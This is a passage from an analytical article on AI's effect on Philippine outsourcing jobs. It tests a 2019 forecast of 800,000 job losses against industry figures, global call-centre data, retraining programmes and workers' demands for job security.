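Companies were still opening sites in 2026. Ammachchi lists a Concentrix centre in Quezon City expected to create 4,000 jobs, and Omega Healthcare's plans to double its Philippine staff to 5,000. Haidee Enriquez, president of the contact-centre association, said the growth of 2025 "counters the common notion that AI brings about job displacement". That growth is evidence against mass displacement, but it doesn't rule out displacement within individual firms, for the reasons above.

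In July 2026 IBPAP (2026) projected that the industry would employ between 1.85 and 2.14 million workers by 2028, down from its earlier target of 2.5 million. The bottom of that range is 50,000 below the 2025 total. Cruz reported that the reasons IBPAP's president, Jack Madrid, gave for the revision included AI, changes in buyers' behaviour and competition from other countries. Madrid linked the low scenario to a shortage of talent, poor infrastructure and policy problems that might discourage investors.

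Punongbayan calculates that the old target would have required growth of about 9.6 percent a year from 2025, and sees the cut as partly a correction of inflated expectations. He also points to proposals in the United States to discourage companies from sending call-centre work abroad. If Philippine employment falls by 2028, economists will have to separate the effects of those measures from the effects of AI.

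Some workers have lost work without appearing in any layoff announcement. Philippine law lets employers put staff on "floating status", which suspends them for up to six months without ending their employment. According to Ammachchi, about 400 Wipro employees in Cebu were put on floating status in late 2025 over alleged poor performance, and the outsourcing company TTEC allegedly left at least 1,500 workers without assignments. Former TTEC workers blamed the loss of a client, Verizon. As reported, neither case is evidence about AI's effect on jobs.

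The BPO Industry Employees Network, a workers' group, said it had documented plans to introduce AI that led to workers being put on floating status, meaning they remain employed but have no work or pay. John Kyle Enero, its vice-president for the Visayas, made the claim in *AI makes BPO easier, but workers fear what comes next* (Guanzon, 2026). IBPAP's total may include some of these workers because they are still employed.

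The only Philippine survey figure on AI-linked job cuts comes from DOLE's research institute. Six percent of the firms it surveyed reported reducing their workforce because of AI, according to the government think tank PIDS in its account of a webinar it held in April 2026. Because this is a share of firms, the number of jobs cut could be a few hundred or many thousands, depending on the firms' size. The study discussed manufacturing and banking as well as IT-BPM.

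Firms may also understate such cuts. The Manila Times' *AI and the entry-level squeeze in BPO* (2026) describes a pseudonymous worker, Jose, whose outsourcing firm gradually automated its reports on staff performance from about 2022. By 2025 the firm had eliminated half his department and recorded the cuts as redundancies. He argued that no company would write "due to AI" on such a filing. One anonymous account cannot show how common this is, but it is a good reason not to treat 6 percent as an upper limit.

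Jose's employer also stopped hiring from outside while it automated, which is how AI could hurt new entrants most. The evidence that it has done so is mainly American. A Stanford study of payroll data, which Punongbayan cites, found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in AI-exposed occupations lagged behind that of their peers in less exposed ones, largely because of weaker hiring. The researchers call the results descriptive and do not claim that AI caused the gap. According to The Manila Times column, nobody has published Philippine outsourcing employment by age, so a fall in entry-level openings there is plausible but unconfirmed. Such a fall would matter because the country produces about 850,000 graduates a year.

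### The global decline in call-centre work

The decline is easier to see outside the Philippines. *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026 by the workforce data company Revelio Labs, puts worldwide call center headcount 5.3 percent below its December 2023 peak. Of 70 quarterly readings since 2009, only the latest eight were lower than a year earlier, and the most recent drop was the steepest.

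The decline began in high-income countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots. That timing is weak evidence that AI caused it, but Revelio also compared call centres with other office work in middle-income countries. The two grew together before ChatGPT, but afterwards call-centre employment stalled or fell while other white-collar work kept growing. A general slowdown in office hiring would not produce that split. AI would, but so could a fall in demand limited to customer service.

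Call-centre employment can fall worldwide while it grows in the Philippines. For example, a company that closes a call centre in Ohio and opens a smaller one in Manila cuts the total number of jobs but adds some in the Philippines. If that has been happening, cheap labour has protected Filipino agents so far, but it will do so only while they cost less than the software.

Revelio also followed people who left call-centre work in middle-income countries. Of those who moved to another job, only 10.8 percent went into technical support, customer success (helping clients get more use from a product) or software and data, where median pay rose by 7 to 13 percent. Half went into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay. Some of these people surely left by choice. Displaced workers would probably do worse, because they have less time to look for a better job.

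### Wrong, early or untestable?

The Philippine outsourcing industry grew by more than half a million workers, so the headline version of the forecast, that AI would put 800,000 outsourcing workers out of a job by 2024, was wrong. Nothing in the record suggests hidden job losses near that scale.

Monterola's own version of the forecast applied to workers "without up-skilling". Nobody has published how many workers learned new skills or what happened to the rest, so strictly the forecast can't be tested, but it is possible to estimate how much retraining would have been needed for it to be right. If 100,000 workers lost their jobs to AI by 2024, the upper limit of DOLE's estimate, and they made up 80 percent of those who had not learned new skills, then that group numbered only 125,000. About nine in ten of the 1.2 million workers of 2019 would have had to learn new skills.

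That is hard to believe. When the contact-centre association surveyed executives about 2025, they ranked the readiness of their staff as the biggest obstacle to using more AI, even though the industry spends about US$1.4 billion a year on training (*IT-business process management revenues top $40B in 2025*, 2026). Many workers evidently still lacked the new skills and had kept their jobs anyway, so the conditional forecast was probably wrong too. It holds only if "compromised" meant that jobs would change, not that they would be lost.

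It is too soon to say whether Monterola's forecast was wrong or only premature. Global call-centre employment is falling, and AI tools are far better than anything he described in 2019, so he may yet prove right that Philippine outsourcing jobs will decline. The size of the loss he forecast is more doubtful. IBPAP's low scenario for 2028 is a loss of 50,000 jobs from the 2025 level. The research firm Avasant put up to 300,000 Philippine jobs at risk within five years, about 16 percent of the present workforce, according to InsiderPH's *Smart's Martirez warns*. In the same report, Anastacio Martirez, chief operating officer of the phone company Smart, said the industry had 18 months before AI would "decimate" it "unless they upskill".

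## Retraining workers and changing firms

When Monterola warned in 2019 about 800,000 outsourcing jobs, he also advised workers, their employers and the government on how to respond. Two years later, a national AI plan that he helped develop turned much of that advice into tasks for government agencies. Training programmes have multiplied since, but no known study shows whether they keep outsourcing workers employed.

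### His advice in 2019

Monterola told workers to learn other skills, according to GMA News. In Cebu, he named programming, technology design, and systems analysis and evaluation as jobs of the future. Call center agents would need considerable retraining for any of these, and the reports of his talk don't include any advice on how they would get it or who would pay.

He urged companies to start upgrading their workers' skills. According to a photo caption in SunStar, AI would handle the basic jobs while trained employees took on more complex and valuable ones. A company has some reason to pay for this training because it keeps the worker, but a call-centre company has little reason to pay for retraining an agent as a programmer, which mostly benefits the next employer.

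Monterola also wanted AI in the school curriculum from kindergarten to grade 12. He said "they", presumably AIM, were lobbying the government for this.

Monterola's *Big Data, Innovation & Entrepreneurship*, slides from about 2019, listed "AI 101010", AIM's plan for a nationwide initiative to teach AI to the top 10,000 students in 10 regions for 10,000 minutes. That is about 167 hours each, or four weeks of full-time study. In classes of 40, it would have taken some 42,000 hours of teaching, a great deal for a school whose data science master's had 42 students that year. No known report shows that AIM carried out the plan. *Asian Institute of Management*, a 2019 profile of AIM's data laboratory by the business school accreditor AACSB, does not mention it.

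Schools have since begun teaching AI on a larger scale. The education department launched its AI programme, Project AGAP.AI, nationally in January 2026, the Daily Tribune (2026) reported. Nearly 796,000 pupils and educators had completed training in AI fundamentals by February 10, according to Manila Bulletin's *DepEd partners with ASEAN to boost AI-powered digital learning in Philippine schools* (2026). Training so many people so soon after the launch suggests that the course was a short introduction, much shorter than 167 hours.

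There is no evidence that Monterola's lobbying brought this about, though AIM helped organise the country's first Day of AI, an event on teaching the subject. School lessons would not have helped the workers he warned in 2019, and even a twelve-year-old who started learning about AI that year would have been only 17 when his forecast period ended.

### The 2021 roadmap

Monterola can fairly be called one of the developers of the national AI roadmap, but it lists no authors, so nobody outside the project can tell which passages are his. The trade department (DTI) engaged him to help draft it and, according to Ibañez (2021), developed it with data scientists from his school. He also helped present it at the launch. The roadmap's figure of a 76 percent automation risk for workers aged 15 to 24 comes from the AIM working paper he co-wrote.

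DTI's *National AI Strategy* sets two workforce goals. The first is to "transform education and nurture future AI talents". DTI wanted secondary schools to require programming and data analysis, which meant training teachers first. It also wanted universities to offer data science as a general course and enrol more graduate students in AI.

The second goal is to "upskill and reskill the workforce". Agencies are to give companies incentives to run training programmes and to send employees to graduate school. They are also to design courses for each industry at three levels:

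- awareness of what AI and data science are, with practice in a program such as Excel;
- applying AI models to existing work, with training in regression (estimating how one quantity depends on others) and in SQL, a language for querying databases;
- specialisation, usually through a graduate degree.

For the third level, DTI gives AIM's master's and doctorate in data science as examples. It also recommends a two-day AIM course for executives. The plan expresses the hope that the country would move from outsourcing to data analytics, and offers as evidence that AIM had opened a graduate programme in data science and other universities were about to follow. But a few dozen graduates a year could not have changed the work of an industry with more than a million employees.

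DTI expected that, in the long run, technical skills would not be enough, and that workers without "creative and emotion-strong skills" would probably become redundant. Call-centre agents already have some of these skills. Mylene Cabalona, who leads the BPO Industry Employees' Network (BIEN), told the Thomson Reuters Foundation in a story carried by BusinessWorld that companies train agents in voice and soft skills such as empathy. But she also said that customer care was the first skill AI would displace. If she is right, AI is already taking over the work that DTI expected to protect workers in the long run. Some agents disagree. One told Davao Today, in *AI agents to wipe out call center industry*, that customers don't feel helped by a machine without empathy.

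At the launch, Monterola said the country could judge the roadmap's success by:

- internet speed and reliability;
- its place in a global innovation index;
- its place in education rankings;
- labour market efficiency and employment;
- the number of new businesses that depend on AI.

The document also lists the arrival of large foreign companies and the returns on AI investment, including its social effects, as measures. None of these measures tracks how many workers retrained or whether they found jobs. A good score on all of them does not mean workers are more secure, because DTI defines labour market efficiency partly as flexibility in hours and working arrangements, and it warns elsewhere in the document that freelance and short-term work weakens job security.

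The government has kept both workforce goals in a later version, Roadmap 2.0, according to a presentation published by PIDS.

### The central bank's 11 minutes

In his 2026 keynote, Monterola described a project under the Bangko Sentral ng Pilipinas, the central bank. Regulators used to spend 40 person-hours reviewing each of 500 financial institutions, or 20,000 person-hours a month, according to The Varsitarian. He said AI tools had cut the process to 11 minutes. If each regulator works 160 hours a month, the old process would have occupied 125 full-time staff.

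It isn't clear whether the 11 minutes cover all 500 institutions or just one. If they cover all 500, the process is about 109,000 times faster and each review takes 1.3 seconds, which can only be the program's running time, with nobody reading the results. If they cover one institution, the process is about 218 times faster and the monthly total is about 92 hours, a little more than half of one full-time job.

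Both figures probably leave out some human work, such as correcting the data that institutions submit, checking the program's conclusions and questioning a bank whose accounts look wrong. By contrast, the article *Philippine managers cut hours of reporting to minutes using everyday AI tools* (2026) states that its times include review and corrections, although the managers supplied those times themselves.

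The Varsitarian doesn't report what happened to the staff. The central bank may have given them more time to investigate the institutions that looked riskiest, which would fit Monterola's view that AI augments people. But the bank supervises a roughly fixed number of institutions, so if it works faster, it needs fewer reviewers unless it decides to supervise more closely. An outsourcing company, by contrast, can cut its prices and win new clients when it works faster.

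The example is also in tension with his advice to workers because, by his figures, AI removed nearly all the hours needed to review a bank's condition. That review is analytical work, much closer to the jobs he recommended than to answering calls.

### Can agents reach the jobs he named?

Dado Banatao, a Filipino technology entrepreneur who started a business incubator with AIM, thought displaced agents could move into data science. He said in a report by MyCebu.ph that most would first need at least the first two years of an engineering degree, including calculus and statistics. An outsourcing worker earns roughly 440,000 pesos (US$7,800) a year, according to Nearshore Americas' *The Big AI Pivot*, so two years of full-time study would cost about 880,000 pesos in lost pay, before any fees.

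Around 2017, Banatao thought AI could raise outsourcing revenue to as much as US$120 billion within two or three years. The industry earned only US$40 billion in 2025, which is a reason to distrust his sense of the market, but he was an engineer and knew what the mathematics involved.

AIM offers a much shorter route. *Transition into AI/ML Without a Technical Background With AIM's Postgraduate Diploma*, an article by Emeritus, which markets the course, describes a 12-month diploma for beginners and non-technical executives that runs from the foundations to deep learning and putting models into use. A year may well be enough to learn to use the tools, but it is unlikely to give most agents the mathematics Banatao had in mind. People who can only use the tools will compete with everyone else who has learned to use them.

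The Asian Institute of Management (AIM) therefore has a financial interest in the advice its professor gives. It promotes the diploma with a forecast of 2.5 million "employment opportunities" in IT-BPM by 2028. That figure was the industry's target for its total workforce, not for vacancies, and IBPAP has since abandoned it. AIM's degree programmes could retrain only a tiny fraction of the outsourcing workforce. Its joint undergraduate degree with the University of Houston has 150 students and admits at most 50 a year, BusinessWorld reported.

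Programming now looks like the weakest of Monterola's three suggestions. Infobae reported in October 2026 that Claude, the AI model made by the American company Anthropic, wrote over 90 percent of Anthropic's code contributions in September. The company's engineers increasingly direct and review code instead of writing it line by line. AI companies adopt such tools sooner than most employers, so Anthropic's figure is a poor guide to the job market in Manila. Still, a former agent with a year of training would seek simple coding work, which AI does most cheaply.

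Systems analysis and evaluation has held up better, because somebody still has to decide what a program should do and check that it does. But people usually learn that judgment on the job, often by writing simple code first. DTI had recognized part of the problem by 2021, when it wrote in the roadmap that demand for highly technical skills would be short-term and that software was already automating some machine learning work.

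One call-centre agent told Davao Today that she was teaching herself to write Excel formulas because she felt she had to compete with AI. Excel is in the first of the roadmap's three levels and is a realistic place to start, although AI tools can also write formulas.

Amihan Global Strategies, a local technology firm, is also trying to train specialists for the industry. *$1-M AI push targets higher-value outsourcing jobs* (Romero-Alcazar, 2026) reports that it is spending US$1 million to develop up to 2,000 AI engineers. That is US$500 each if it trains all 2,000, who would equal about one in every thousand outsourcing workers. The country may not keep all the specialists it trains. Economists and education experts quoted in Newsbytes.PH's *PH urged to rethink workforce strategy as AI threatens clerical jobs* (2026) warned that skilled Filipinos continue to look for better opportunities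 abroad.

### Do companies train their workers?

Emmanuel David of the Alliance of Call Center Workers says that companies have stopped training their staff altogether, according to Nearshore Americas. But IBPAP says that many companies are "proactively training" employees in subjects including programming, data science and AI ethics, BusinessWorld reported. John Kyle Enero of BIEN told Guanzon that outsourcing workers are used to training, but that it brings them higher productivity targets instead of higher pay.

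All three may be describing different companies or different kinds of training. The industry estimates that it spends US$1.4 billion a year on training, or about US$740 per worker. If that is anywhere near right, David's statement can't be true of the whole industry. But because so many agents leave each year, much of the money must go on teaching new recruits a client's products and procedures, which does little for someone whose job disappears.

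High turnover also discourages companies from teaching skills that workers can take to a competitor. DTI's roadmap mentions a possible remedy, an industry fund through which companies would share the cost of training. However, the study DTI cited proposed a voluntary levy, so companies that prefer to hire other firms' trained staff could decline to pay.

Companies can also automate too quickly for workers to retrain. In late 2024, an outsourcing company in the city of Bacolod introduced AI tools in its contact centre and dismissed more than 120 workers days later, Nearshore Americas reported.

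In October 2019, IBPAP announced programmes to reskill and upskill one million workers over five years, according to Ibañez (2019). By May 2021, its president, Rey Untal, was pointing to a lack of upskilling opportunities for professionals. The government now aims to upskill one million outsourcing workers by 2028, the same number as in the 2019 plan, and President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. has said there is enough money to retrain 340,000, as Nearshore Americas reported. No known report shows how many workers the 2019 plan reached.

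Geducos (2026) reports in *PBBM pushes AI, digital upskilling for 'jobs of the future'* that Marcos was still calling for more AI and digital training in August 2026. Newsbytes.PH's *Converge, IBPAP team up on AI upskilling for BPO workers* (2026) reports that the internet provider Converge had joined IBPAP a month earlier, and that its chief executive spoke of the need to "level up the skills of our workers".

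Examples of completed training are harder to find. The science department aims to train at least 10,000 "AI-capable" workers, according to Explained PH's *DOST to train 10K 'AI-ready' Filipinos to fast-track national AI strategy*. One of its AI programmes reached just over 400 people in its first year, according to DOST-ASTI's *DOST Marks First Year of AI Flagship Program with R&D Prototypes*. They were researchers, government staff and people from small businesses, so few, if any, were call-centre agents.

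These numbers are targets, budgets and attendance counts. To judge whether retraining works, researchers would need to know how many trainees had jobs a year later, what they earned, and how similar untrained workers had done. No known Philippine programme has published this for outsourcing workers. Monterola's slides from about 2019 give an average salary increase of about 252 percent for graduates of one AIM master's degree, but AIM selects its students, and the slides include no comparison group. The closest independent evidence is not encouraging. Revelio Labs found that among workers in middle-income countries who left call centres for other jobs, only about one in ten went into technical or customer-success roles.

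Even good training would not determine how many jobs there are. IBPAP's plan for 2028 prioritizes AI skills over headcount. Newsbytes.PH's *IT-BPM roadmap puts AI skills, higher-value services at center of 2028 push* (2026) reports expected revenue of US$43.3 billion with 1.85 million workers in the plan's low scenario, and US$50.5 billion with 2.14 million in the high one. Revenue per worker is about US$23,500 in both, roughly 10 percent more than in 2025, so the difference of 290,000 jobs comes from how much work the country wins. Better skills may help it win that work, but so would lower costs and favourable policy abroad.

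### The workers' case for job security

Worker groups object to relying on retraining, though they mostly don't oppose retraining itself. Enero argues that reskilling alone can't guarantee employment, and he says he objects to companies using AI to justify cutting costs at workers' expense, not to the technology. BIEN lobbied in October 2026 for a bill against floating status, and Enero cited a proposed resolution to investigate how outsourcing companies introduce AI and whether workers have a say.

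Cabalona told the Thomson Reuters Foundation that unions were the only way to protect outsourcing workers, because they could press for higher wages, secure jobs and safe conditions. She described the industry as non-unionised and said the government seemed to want to keep it that way to attract investors. BIEN also supports a proposed law, the Magna Carta for BPO Workers, that would set a standard entry-level wage.

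*BPO employees to halt work if AI threats not resolved* (Ayeng, 2026) reports that in November 2026 another group, BPO Employees Solidarity, threatened a national work stoppage called the "National Day to Disconnect". The group cited the outsourcing company TaskUs, where account closures and restructuring had reportedly affected more than 1,000 regular employees. It alleged forced redeployment, demotions and wage cuts. Its demands include retraining, consultation, fair redeployment, income protection and help finding new jobs.

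Monterola's advice, as reported, doesn't cover how workers would support themselves while they studied or what would happen to those who couldn't become programmers. Income protection and job placement would fill that gap. Unions could also bargain for a share of the gains when AI makes agents more productive, which would address Enero's complaint about higher targets without higher pay.

Bargaining with a local employer has limits when a foreign client controls the work. The client can end its contract or replace the service with software, and higher labour costs might lead it to do so sooner. BPO Employees Solidarity wants clients to share legal liability for violations of outsourced workers' rights, which would solve part of that problem. The group has little power to bring this about yet. It expected just over 100 workers at the assembly where it planned to discuss collective action,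 in an industry that employs 1.9 million.
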